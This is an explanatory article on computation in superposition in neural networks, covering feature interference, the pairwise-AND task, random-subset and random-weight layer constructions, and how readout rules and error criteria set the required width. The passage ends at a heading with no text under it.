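# Computation in superposition and its theoretical capacity limits

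## Storing many features and computing with them

A neural network layer computes in superposition when it evaluates more functions of its input than it has neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal numbers to work out what procedure the network follows. Researchers in this field would like to explain a layer neuron by neuron, but this fails if a layer of a thousand neurons carries out a hundred thousand small computations, each spread over many neurons. So it matters whether networks can compute this way, how many functions a layer can handle, and how much error results.

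A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and another fixed number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Most theory of superposition uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its width, n, is the number of neurons in it. For any given set of input values, the layer's n outputs form its activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space.

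### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that a text is in French, for example, or that it mentions a dog. Theorists usually model a feature as a yes/no variable, equal to 1 when the property holds (the feature is then active) and 0 otherwise. The letter m stands for the number of features. In the standard model each feature has its own direction, a fixed list of n numbers, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. A readout is a rule that recovers a feature's value from the layer. The simplest readout is a weighted sum of the neurons with the feature's own direction as the weights. (Papers disagree about letters: d is the number of neurons in some and the number of features in others. Throughout, n counts neurons and m counts features.)

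If the number of features m is no larger than the number of neurons n, the feature directions can all be orthogonal, and every readout returns exactly 0 or 1. If m is larger than n, some directions must overlap. Storing features this way is called representational superposition, and the unwanted contribution of other active features to a readout is called interference.

A two-dimensional space can store three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show how much the readouts depend on which features are active together.

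| Active features | Activation vector | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | Readouts after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and recovery is perfect. With two active, both are recovered at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input. Formally, at most s features are active, with s far below both n and m.

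Researchers became interested in superposition because many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons can also occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues describe two features with perpendicular directions on two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. However, a network that computes in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, as Adler and Shavit (2024) note in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

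### Why storage is cheap

Unlike a two-dimensional space, a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. The classical explanation is a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any m points in a space of any dimension, the lemma guarantees a map into a much lower-dimensional space that changes the distances between the points by no more than a chosen small percentage. The dimension of the new space grows only with the logarithm of m. Applying the map to m perpendicular arrows of length 1, which need m dimensions, gives m nearly perpendicular arrows of nearly the same length in a number of dimensions proportional to log m.

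Random choice is enough to find m nearly orthogonal directions in a space of n neurons. If each entry of each direction is independently +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, the overlap of two directions is typically about 1/√n, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds a tolerance μ is at most 2·exp(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once n exceeds 4·ln(m)/μ², the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below 1, and a set of m directions that all respect it must exist. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.1, this requires about 5,500 neurons, and a trillion features would need only twice as many. If each feature is 0 or 1 and at most four are active at a time, interference on any readout is at most 0.4, so rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers every feature.

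With s active features the interference can reach s·μ, so keeping the readout error to ε requires μ = ε/s and a width proportional to s²·log(m)/ε². The width grows quadratically with s but only logarithmically with m. The slow growth with m is less surprising in terms of information. Picking out which four of a million features are active takes about 75 bits, and a few thousand neurons can hold far more than that. Shi and colleagues warn that separation between pairs of directions does not by itself guarantee that their sums can be recovered. The three directions in the plane, for example, were as far apart as three can be, but they still cancelled.

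Results in this field usually describe growth, not exact sizes. O(g) means at most some constant times g once the numbers are large, Ω(g) means at least some constant times g, and Θ(g) means both. For fixed s and ε, storage takes n = O(log m) neurons. A tilde, as in Õ(√m), means the bound also omits powers of log m, which can be large. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and its fourth power is about 160,000, so a bound with a tilde may be of little use as an estimate for a network of realistic size.

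### From storing two features to computing their AND

A layer that only stores features passes on what it received. A useful layer makes new features out of old ones, and the simplest new feature is a logical AND: French text *and* a mention of a dog. Let x and y be two yes/no features, stored so well that weighted sums recover both exactly. Their AND still does not come for free. Any weighted sum with an offset, g(x, y) = αx + βy + γ, satisfies

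g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1).

For the AND, the left side should be 0 + 1 and the right side 0 + 0. The sizes of the errors in the four cases must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more. The best choice, x/2 + y/2 − 1/4, is off by exactly 1/4 in all four cases.

The best linear approximation of "x AND y" has an error of 1/4, but it does not compute the AND. Adding it to the best linear approximation of "u AND v" gives (x + y + u + v − 1)/2, which would be the same if the four variables were paired differently.

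A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two binary features x and y. The expression ReLU(x + y − 1) equals ReLU(−1) = 0 when neither feature is active, ReLU(0) = 0 when one is, and ReLU(1) = 1 when both are. The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair among m features uses one such neuron per pair, which takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use this layer of monosemantic neurons as their baseline in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They prove that, on sparse inputs, a layer needs far fewer neurons if each one serves many pairs. The saving is limited, because although the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons n, the number it can compute grows only about as n² under the assumptions that Adler and Shavit make.

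### Two uses of the term

Computation in superposition, then, means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse features than the layer has neurons. The term covers two rather different situations.

Sometimes only the hidden neurons are scarce. Each input feature arrives on its own line, free of interference, as x and y did above, and each output also has its own line. An early example is a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Some researchers reserve the name compressed computation for this case and do not count it as computation in superposition.

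In the more demanding case, the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. The layer receives n numbers that encode more than n overlapping features, and it must output its results in a form that another layer of the same kind can use. This happens in a deep network with more features than neurons at every layer.

Interference now enters before the neuron applies its threshold, which can make the output wrong. Suppose overlaps can be as large as 0.1, x is active, y is not, and three other features are active. The readout of x can then be as high as 1.3 and that of y as high as 0.4, so the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) can output 0.7 when it should output 0. When only one of x and y is active, their sum without interference is exactly at the threshold, so any net positive interference makes the output positive.

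Hänni and colleagues construct networks that compute all pairwise ANDs. The width these networks need grows as a power of log m when the inputs arrive on separate lines, but as a power of m when the inputs are themselves in superposition. They also point out that the earlier toy models, including the absolute-value network, never had inputs in superposition. A capacity shown for separate input lines does not carry over to the inside of a deep network without further argument.

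### Three senses of "represented"

Counting the features in a layer requires a rule for deciding whether the layer contains a given feature. Hänni and colleagues give three such rules.

- A feature is *linearly separable* (or weakly linearly represented) if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons is lower on every input where the feature is 0 than on every input where it is 1. The gap between the two groups can be as small as one likes.
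- A feature is *ε-linearly represented* if one fixed weighted sum, plus a constant, lies within ε of the feature's value on every admissible input. In symbols, |r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x, where a(x) is the activation vector, r the list of readout weights and f(x) the feature's value.
- A set of features is *ReLU-linearly represented* if weighted sums followed by a ReLU, one per feature, come close to the true values on average. The bound applies to the expected length of the error vector across all m features, so a large error on a rare input does little harm.

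The three directions in the plane show how these notions differ. If at most one feature is active at a time, the ReLU readouts are exact, while any weighted sum plus a constant has a worst-case error of at least 1/6. If two features may be active, this lower bound rises to 1/3. If all three may be active, none of the features is even linearly separable, because the full and empty patterns map to the same point. But if joint activations are rare enough, the average error stays small and the features still count as ReLU-linearly represented.

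The choice matters most for what a further layer can do. Suppose two neurons carry numbers x and y anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the two features be "x is positive" and "y is positive". Both are linearly separable, since each neuron on its own separates one of them. The AND of the two features is 0 at the point (−0.001, 1) and 1 at (0.001, 1). A further layer has finite weights, so its output cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. If two such points are close enough together, any readout of the next layer must give nearly equal values at both, so it cannot be close to 0 at one and close to 1 at the other. A wider layer does not fix this, because for any finite set of weights there are still points this close together.

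The argument establishes that no further layer can guarantee a gap between yes and no, and without a gap later layers can do little with the result. Hänni and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this example, that the AND is not linearly separable after the further layer. That seems too strong for the example as they give it, because the smaller of x and y is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it. The stronger conclusion does hold if one feature counts zero as positive and the other does not.

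ε-linear features do combine. Feed the readouts of x and y into ReLU(x + y − 1). Each readout is off by less than ε, so the neuron's total is off by less than 2ε, and since a ReLU never enlarges a difference, the output is within 2ε of the AND. Subtracting that output from ReLU(x + y) gives the OR, with the same bound. The error has doubled, and in a deep network it could double again at every layer unless something pushes it back down.

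ReLU-linear features have a different problem. Two given features are rarely active together in sparse inputs, so an average over these inputs puts little weight on the only cases where their AND equals 1. In the plane, the readouts of features 1 and 2 after the ReLU are 1 and 0 when only feature 1 is active, and 0.5 and 0.5 when both are active. Both pairs sum to 1, so a neuron that adds the readouts cannot distinguish the two cases. This kind of readout also needs one ReLU neuron per feature, which is impossible in a layer with fewer neurons than features.

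Hänni and colleagues accordingly state their results for ε-linear representation. Later theoretical work has used the same definition, including *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a paper on trained codes with more features than dimensions. Hänni and colleagues write that the definition might have to change if fully reverse-engineering real networks turned up features that can't be read with a weighted sum.

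## One layer that computes every pairwise AND

The universal AND task, or U-AND, is a simple test of how much one layer can compute. Its inputs are m yes/no features, at most s of them active at once, and its outputs are the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A layer solves the task if its neurons ε-linearly represent every AND. Only an ε below 1/4 shows that the layer has computed something, because weighted sums of the inputs already achieve an error of 1/4.

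A layer that solves U-AND also makes every other yes/no function of two inputs readable, with at most twice the error, if the inputs themselves remain readable. For example, the OR of x and y is x + y minus their AND, and their exclusive or (true when exactly one is active) is x + y minus twice their AND.

### Random subsets and averaging

Hänni and colleagues let each neuron read a random subset of the inputs, instead of using the obvious layer with one neuron per pair. Each input has weight 1 into a given neuron with probability p, and weight 0 otherwise. All biases are −1, so a neuron outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are active. To read the AND of x and y, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

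Suppose one of these shared neurons also has k other active inputs in its subset. Its output depends on x and y as follows.

- If both are active, the neuron outputs 1 + k. The right answer is 1, so the error is k.
- If only one is active, it outputs k. The right answer is 0, so the error is again k.
- If neither is active, it outputs k − 1 when k is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. A single unrelated feature does no harm here, because the bias absorbs it.

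Interference in this design can only increase the readout, and averaging over the shared neurons keeps the increase small. Each unrelated active feature belongs to only a fraction p of those neurons. If at least one of x and y is active, each unrelated active feature therefore adds about p to the average, and r of them give an expected error of r·p. If neither is active, a shared neuron adds error only when it includes at least two unrelated active features, so the expected error is only about p²·r(r − 1)/2.

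This favours a small p, but a pair shares only about n·p² neurons, and the average is reliable only when it covers many neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√n, so p shrinks as the layer grows while each pair still shares about log⁴m neurons. Their bound on the error is of order s²·log²m/√n when x or y is active and s³·log⁴m/n when neither is. With s fixed, they then use a looser bound of log⁴m/√n for both cases. Setting this equal to ε gives a width of n = O(log⁸m/ε²), which is polylogarithmic in m.

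The number of input features, m, matters so little because it does not affect the expected error. It matters only because one random draw has to work for every pair at once. There are about m³/2 ways to combine a pair with one unrelated feature, and in each the unrelated feature might belong to far more than its share of the pair's neurons. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of neurons the pair shares, so a number proportional to log m is enough to offset the m³/2 combinations. A similar argument covers the inputs, since there are only about mˢ ways to activate s features, and Hänni and colleagues show that the probability of failure on any one of them falls faster than every power of m. For large m the total probability of failure is then below 1, so some choice of subsets works on every admissible input. The proof does not identify that choice, but almost any random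 draw will work.

Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves a minimum width of about √m′ for m′ outputs. The width in this result is below that minimum because the bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs with inputs and outputs in superposition, and U-AND is one fixed list.

### A worked example with 10,000 neurons

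For m = 1,000 inputs and n = 10,000 neurons, the formula for p isn't useful. With base-2 logarithms it gives 0.99, so nearly every neuron would read nearly every input. A connection probability of 0.1 works better. Each neuron then reads about 100 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 100 neurons. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about fifty times the number of neurons, and each neuron helps compute about 5,000 of them.

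This layer uses fewer neurons than a layer with one neuron per pair, but it has roughly as many nonzero input weights (about a million, compared with 999,000).

The table gives the average readout for a pair. The number in brackets is the spread (the standard deviation) across pairs.

| Members of the pair that are active | Correct AND | One unrelated feature active | Two unrelated features active |
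|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.10 (0.03) | 1.20 (0.04) |
| one | 0 | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.04) |
| neither | 0 | 0 exactly | 0.01 (0.01) |

The averages follow from p = 0.1, and the spread comes from the random choice of subsets. An unrelated feature belongs to an average of 10 of a pair's 100 shared neurons, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 neurons, or 0.03 after averaging. These errors are fixed once the subsets are chosen, so if a third feature belongs to 18 of the neurons that x and y share, it disturbs their AND by 0.18 every time.

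On any given input, most pairs are in the bottom row of the table, where neither feature is active. If exactly three features are active, three of the 499,500 ANDs are true, and their readouts average 1.1. Another 2,991 pairs have one active member, with readouts averaging 0.2. The remaining 496,506 have no active member, with readouts of about 0.03. The best weighted sum of the inputs would be off by 0.25 on every output. Because the interference is always positive, subtracting a constant from each readout can also reduce the largest typical errors. Subtracting 0.1 turns readouts of 0.2 into 0.1 and readouts of 0 into −0.1.

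The worst-case errors are much larger than the average ones. There are about 250 billion ways to combine a pair with two unrelated features, and by a binomial estimate, roughly a thousand of them give a readout above 0.5 when the correct answer is 0, so rounding would report a false AND. Since ε-linear representation must hold for every admissible input, this layer fails the strict definition at s = 3 for any useful ε, although it is nearly right on almost every input.

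The design also depends heavily on sparsity. When ten features are active, the readout for a pair with only one active member averages 0.9, which is hard to distinguish from the readout for a true AND on a sparser input.

### When the inputs are in superposition

So far each input has had its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the natural adaptation is to recover each feature with a weighted sum, then sum the recovered features over the same random subsets. Both steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix of input weights, and the layer has no extra neurons.

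However, each neuron now adds up readouts that are all slightly wrong. For random feature directions, one active feature disturbs the readout of any other by about 1/√n, with a random sign. A neuron that reads p·m features adds up p·m of these disturbances for each active feature. Because the signs are random, the total grows only as the square root of their number, to about √(p·m/n). This has to stay well below 1, or neurons will fire when they should not. Since p cannot be much smaller than 1/√n without leaving some pairs with no shared neurons, we need m < n^(3/2), up to logarithms, which means the width must be at least about m^(2/3).

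In the example, with p = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the layer soon reaches this limit as m grows. With m = 20,000 features, each neuron would read 2,000 of them, and a single active feature would disturb each neuron's total by about 0.45. With 100,000 features, the disturbance would be about 1, as large as the threshold.

Hänni and colleagues are inconsistent about this width. Their abstract gives Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons as enough for all pairwise ANDs with inputs in superposition, but their Theorem 2 gives Õ(√m/ε²) for the same task. In the proof sketch, they say only that careful tracking of the error terms leads to √m. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000.

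The detailed argument in Hänni and colleagues' appendix is for a different task, in which the layer computes only about m chosen pairs. Each chosen pair gets its own random set of neurons, and each input feeds the sets of all the pairs it belongs to. An input that belongs to very many pairs would cause too much interference, so the proof splits the list of pairs into balanced groups. Hänni and colleagues justify this step only by mentioning an inductive argument. When the input interference has its usual size of 1/√n, the design works for up to about n^(3/2) features and as many outputs, which again means a width of m^(2/3). Adler and Shavit also read the result as a width of about m′^(2/3) for m′ outputs.

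The appendix then derives Theorem 2 from this result by keeping only √m of the inputs and choosing all of their pairs, about m/2 in total, but this does not give the stated width. With M = √m inputs left, the width m^(2/3) equals M^(4/3), which is more neurons than inputs, so the inputs need not be in superposition. There is therefore a clear argument for the exponent 2/3, for all pairs as well as for chosen ones, but the exponent 1/2 does not follow from the random-subset design. A layer of width √m does exist for inputs with a fixed number of active features, but that result is supported by a third theorem, about networks that nobody has designed.

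### An untrained layer already contains the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights solves U-AND. They draw each input weight independently from a zero-mean normal distribution and set all biases to zero. With Ω̃(1/ε²) neurons, such a layer makes every pairwise AND readable to within ε, except with negligible probability. Only the readout depends on the pair. For the AND of x and y, it gives each neuron a positive weight if that neuron's input weights for x and y have the same sign, and an equally large negative weight if they have opposite signs.

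A simplified case with weights of +1 and −1 shows why this works. Four types of neuron occur equally often.

| Weights for x and y | Sign in the readout | Output if neither is active | Output if only x is active | Output if only y is active | Output if both are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | + | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | − | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
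| Signed total | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Half the signed total is exactly the AND. With normally distributed weights and other active features, the outputs vary from neuron to neuron, but the same cancellation holds on average. If y is inactive, its weight doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the weight's sign is as likely to add that output to the signed total as to subtract it. If x and y are both active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger positive or negative inputs to the ReLU. The ReLU discards the negative inputs and keeps the positive ones, so neurons whose weights have matching signs have a higher average output than the others.

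For m = 1,000 inputs, n = 10,000 neurons and three active features, the expected readout is exactly 0 or 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The random-subset layer has larger errors, about 0.2, on the 2,991 pairs with one active member, and smaller errors, about 0.03, on the nearly half a million pairs with none. Neither layer is clearly better, but the random-subset layer is preferable if false alarms among pairs with no active member matter most.

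The sign-based readout has to be scaled for a particular number of active features, a limitation the short statement of the theorem omits. This is because the difference between matching and opposite neurons shrinks roughly as 1/√s as more unrelated features become active. With the scale set for three active features, a true AND reads about 1.4 when only its two features are active and about 0.8 when two unrelated features are active too. In the full proof, Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that all activation vectors have about the same length, which holds if the number of active features is fixed. If it varies, they add a small network that evens out the lengths, which raises the depth from one layer to three.

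The full proof also covers inputs in superposition, where a random layer does much better than random subsets. Each neuron applies its threshold to a random weighted sum of the n numbers it receives, without first recovering particular features. The readout then recovers each AND by averaging over all n neurons. For any fixed s, the number of features m can be as large as any fixed power of n, with an error of about 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. Taking m = n² gives the width √m of Theorem 2. The proof shows only that a weighted sum can recover the ANDs. If they are used as inputs to another layer, error can accumulate, and the limit of about n^(3/2) features returns.

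### What the existence proofs leave open

The theorems describe how the number of neurons grows, and their constants can cancel the benefit at any realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that the eighth power of log₂m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. For ε = 0.1, the formula log⁸m/ε² then gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair.

Much of this excess comes from the proof, not the design. If p stays fixed while m grows, the width needed for a given s and ε grows only in proportion to log m. For a million features, with s = 3, ε = 0.1 and a connection probability of 0.025, about eight million neurons are enough to guarantee the error on every admissible input, while one neuron per pair would take half a trillion. A thousand features would still need several million neurons, compared with 499,500 for one neuron per pair. Under a strict worst-case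 guarantee, the design therefore saves neurons only when the number of features is large.

The random-subset theorem also doesn't show whether training would find such a layer. The theorem about untrained layers helps somewhat, since it shows that training can start from weights that already make the ANDs readable and would only need to find the readouts. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on U-AND with each input on its own line and found dense weights, with every neuron responding to every input, instead of sparse random subsets. Training produced a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer was frozen at random values. This supports the random-layer account of how a network might learn to compute ANDs, at least in a toy setting where the loss rewards computing all of them.

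"Readable" means only that suitable readout weights exist. In the worked example, the readouts for all 499,500 ANDs have about 50 million nonzero weights in total, and whoever builds them must know which inputs each neuron reads. To use a given AND, a later layer would have to contain the relevant readout weights, and it could use only some of the ANDs. Shi and colleagues note that the theorem about random layers means a probe (a readout fitted from outside the network) can recover an AND that the network never uses.

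## How the readout rule and the definition of error set the required width

Published widths for seemingly identical tasks can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Shi and colleagues trace many of these apparent conflicts to differences in the allowed readouts, the assumed feature distribution and the permitted error. The U-AND theorems use weighted sums as readouts and bound the error on every admissible input. Other choices lead to very different widths, even for the simpler task of reading back stored features.

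### Reading values and reading yes or no

Weighted sums of n neurons cannot recover the exact values of m features when m is larger than n. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves a lower bound on the error for linear readouts scaled to return 1 when only their own feature is active. For any arrangement of feature directions, the average squared interference between two features is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), or about 1/n when m is much larger than n. Random directions with the best linear readout come within 0.05% of this minimum, so choosing the directions more carefully can't lower the average interference much.

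A yes/no answer is easier to read out, because interference causes an error only when it pushes a readout across a threshold. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a single number h = x − y stores two features. ReLU(h) recovers x and ReLU(−h) recovers y unless both are active, so the two readouts explain nearly all the variance when features are rare. The best linear readout explains only half of it, however rare the features are.

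### Every input or almost every input

A width of order s²·log m guarantees accurate storage even for the worst input, where all the interference pushes a readout the same way. On a typical input with random directions, the interference partly cancels and totals about √(s/n), so a width proportional to s keeps a typical readout within a fixed tolerance.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the extra width used to cover the worst case is nearly unavoidable for linear readouts. To guarantee a fixed error on every input, any choice of directions and readout weights needs a width of at least order (s²/log s)·log(m/s).

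The proof of the lower bound uses the m × m matrix of overlaps between each feature's readout weights and every feature's direction, which has rank at most n. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If n is too small, every large group of features must therefore contain a pair with an overlap above ε/s. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2s others interfering with it this strongly. At least s of those push its readout in the same direction, and activating them together produces an error above ε.

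Garg and colleagues show that linear recovery can still work when all the feature directions point nearly the same way, if the readout weights can differ from the directions. They therefore could not rule out linear recovery just by arguing that some directions must lie close together.

Applying a threshold to the readout does not avoid this bound if the result must be right on every input. If a feature's readout is scaled to 1 when the feature is active alone, its threshold must be below 1. When that feature is absent but s others each add more than 1/s to its readout, the readout exceeds 1 and the feature is wrongly detected. Garg and colleagues conclude that the required width still grows nearly quadratically in s with a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU. Solving for all features jointly reduces this growth. The classical method from compressed sensing finds the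 feature values with the smallest total magnitude that reproduce the stored vector, and it needs a width of only order s·log(m/s). However, it has to solve an optimisation problem, which one layer of neurons does not do.

The two choices can be compared for a million features with ten active. The table gives approximate widths for random directions.

| Requirement | On every input | On almost every input |
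|---|---|---|
| Every value correct to within 0.1 | 553,000 | 28,000 |
| Every yes/no answer correct | 22,000 | 550 |

The left column gives widths that guarantee the result, calculated from the bound 4·ln(m)/μ² in the discussion of storage, with μ = 0.01 and μ = 0.05. The right column treats interference as normally distributed with standard deviation √(s/n). The largest of a million such values is about √(2·ln m) = 5.3 standard deviations, and keeping it below 0.1 takes about 28,000 neurons. Yes/no answers only require the highest readout among the inactive features to stay below the lowest among the ten active ones, which is about 2.1 standard deviations below 1. This happens once 5.3 + 2.1 = 7.4 standard deviations fit between 0 and 1, at n = 10 × 7.4², or about 550 neurons.

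At that width the largest interference is about 0.7, so some readouts are very inaccurate estimates of the feature values. But a threshold at 0.7 still classifies nearly every feature correctly, and slightly more width makes an error unlikely.

### One threshold unit for each AND

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from recovering features to computing with them. In its model, each feature direction has n independent, normally distributed entries with variance 1/n, so its length is about 1. Each input activates s of the m features, chosen at random independently of the directions, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions. To compute the AND of features x and y, a threshold unit adds their readouts and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a bias. Without interference the total is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious bias is 1.5.

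Requiring all m(m − 1)/2 gates to work can mean either that the expected number of wrong gates tends to zero as s and m/s grow, or that the probability of every gate being right tends to one. The first condition implies the second, because the probability of at least one error is never larger than the expected number of errors. The converse fails because a rare failure can make many gates wrong at once.

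Bursts occur because gates share features. Suppose ten of a million features are active and n = 2,560, which makes the standard deviation of the interference on each readout 1/16. A gate with one active input gives a false positive if the interference on its two readouts adds up to more than 0.5, or eight standard deviations. Each draw consists of a random set of directions and a random input. In about one draw in 3,000, some active feature's readout is at least four standard deviations too high. About 32 of the million inactive features will also have readouts at least that high, and each of them forms a false AND with the same active feature. The other draws usually have no such errors, but the bursts raise the average.

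If no feature appears in more than one gate, this effect disappears and both criteria require the same width. When different active features have separate sets of partners, Li and colleagues find that sharing features between gates reduces the width needed for all gates to be right only once each active feature has more partners than there are active features. When every AND is computed, each feature has far more partners than that.

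### The ball and the box

A two-dimensional plot can show the difference between the criteria. Each gate with one active input is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the interference on its active feature and whose vertical coordinate is the interference on its inactive feature, both in standard deviations. A gate fails if its coordinates add up to more than a limit, so the failing points lie beyond a diagonal line.

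The expected number of errors depends only on each gate's own probability of failing, so it would be the same if all s(m − s) gates had independent interference. The points would then fill a disc of radius √(2·ln(s(m − s))), which is 5.7 when ten of a million features are active. Li and colleagues call this shape the ball, because gates with more inputs need more dimensions.

There are only s different horizontal coordinates and m − s different vertical ones, so the points form a grid that fills a box with half-width L₁ = √(2·ln s) and half-height L₀ = √(2·ln(m − s)), here 2.1 and 5.3. The corners of the box lie on the edge of the disc, but the disc extends further along the diagonal, so the largest sum of coordinates is 8.0 in the disc and 7.4 in the box. The line only has to clear the box for all gates to be right.

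The required width also depends on the bias. The highest total for a gate with one active input is about L₁ + L₀ standard deviations above 1, and the lowest total for a gate with two is about 2L₁ standard deviations below 2. A bias of 1.5 gives both kinds of gate the same margin, although those with one active input are far more numerous and need more. If the bias is adjustable, 3L₁ + L₀ standard deviations only have to fit between 1 and 2, which gives n = s(3L₁ + L₀)². The table lists the resulting thresholds. In the limit of large sizes, a width any fixed percentage above the threshold meets the criterion, and a width any fixed percentage below it fails.

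| Criterion | Bias | Required width | Limit when ln s is negligible beside ln m | Width for s = 10, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors tend to zero | 1.5 | 8s(L₁² + L₀²) | 16·s·ln m | 2,580 |
| All gates right | 1.5 | 4s(L₁ + L₀)² | 8·s·ln m | 2,190 |
| Expected errors tend to zero | best | 2s(√2·L₁ + √(L₁² + L₀²))² | 4·s·ln m | 1,520 |
| All gates right | best | s(3L₁ + L₀)² | 2·s·ln m | 1,370 |

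The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are inaccurate at this size. They would give widths of 2,210, 1,105, 553 and 276, but they neglect the logarithm of 10, which is a sixth of the logarithm of a million. The required widths differ by less than a factor of two here, compared with a factor of eight in the limit. Moving the bias saves about 40% of the width, while relaxing the error criterion to require only that all gates are probably right saves 10 to 15%.

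Even the full formulas are only leading-order approximations, and with ten active features they give widths that are too high. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues replace L₁ with the level that, on average, one of the s active readouts exceeds, and L₀ with the level that, on average, one of the m − s inactive readouts exceeds. These levels are 1.28 and 4.75 here, which lowers the two estimated widths for getting all gates right to about 1,460 and 740. But these widths are in the middle of a gradual transition, and the theory predicts that only about a third of draws are free of errors at the first width and about a sixth at the second.

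By the same leading-order method, a layer that computes the OR of every pair needs s(L₁ + 3L₀)², or about 3,200 dimensions. Pairs with no active member are by far the most common, and an OR unit must output 0 for them even when the two highest inactive readouts fall in the same pair. Recovering each feature with its own threshold takes only about 550 dimensions, so a network could recover the features first and then compute the ANDs from clean bits, but this requires an extra layer with m threshold units.

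### How well the simulations match

Li and colleagues can simulate such a network without building the directions, because the readouts in their model have an exact joint distribution that depends on s normal variables for the active features, m − s for the inactive ones and one shared scale. Only the most extreme inactive readouts can cause a first error, so the program samples those directly. It can therefore simulate 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion, with 4,096 draws for each setting.

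At 1.35 times the transition width predicted for the best bias, every gate was right in 3,984 of 4,096 draws. With the bias that minimises the width for expected errors, every gate was right in 3,912 draws, and with a bias of 1.5, in only 2. At the predicted transition, 14 to 16% of draws were error-free for s = 64, 256 and 1,024; the prediction was about 15%. Results were similar for three-input AND, two-input OR and the majority of three inputs. With 1,024 active features, at most 3.8% of draws were error-free at 0.9 times the predicted width, and at least 82.7% at 1.2 times.

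The two criteria also give different results in the simulations. In the most extreme setting, with 1,024⁶⁴ features and a bias of 1.5, all 4,096 draws were free of errors at 1.5 times the transition width, while the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. No network has that many features, but the same problem appears at smaller sizes. In another setting, the simulated draws averaged 0.063 errors, with a standard error of 0.011, when the true expectation was 0.327. Estimating the mean number of errors by sampling can therefore give a wrong answer with a small standard error. The capacity of classical associative memories similarly depends on the error criterion.

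These simulations are strong evidence that the formulas describe the model, but they don't test the model against trained networks. Li and colleagues prove that, with a bias of 1.5, a width of order 16·s·ln(sm) is still enough to meet the expected-error criterion for a broad class of independent, non-normal entries. They leave open whether the thresholds for getting every gate right also hold for such entries. Those thresholds also assume that every gate uses the same pair of weights and the same bias, and a rule that adapts to each gate might need less width.

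Learned directions may be harder to read out than random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* covers 40 released matrices of feature directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another network's activations into many sparse features. Even with the best linear readout, all 40 had higher average squared interference than random directions of the same shape, by 0.6% to 20%. As more features are active at once, at least one eventually can't be detected by any weighted sum with a threshold. Every matrix reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. This second measure is a worst case, but it suggests the widths calculated for random directions are somewhat too small for real networks.

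### What these widths count

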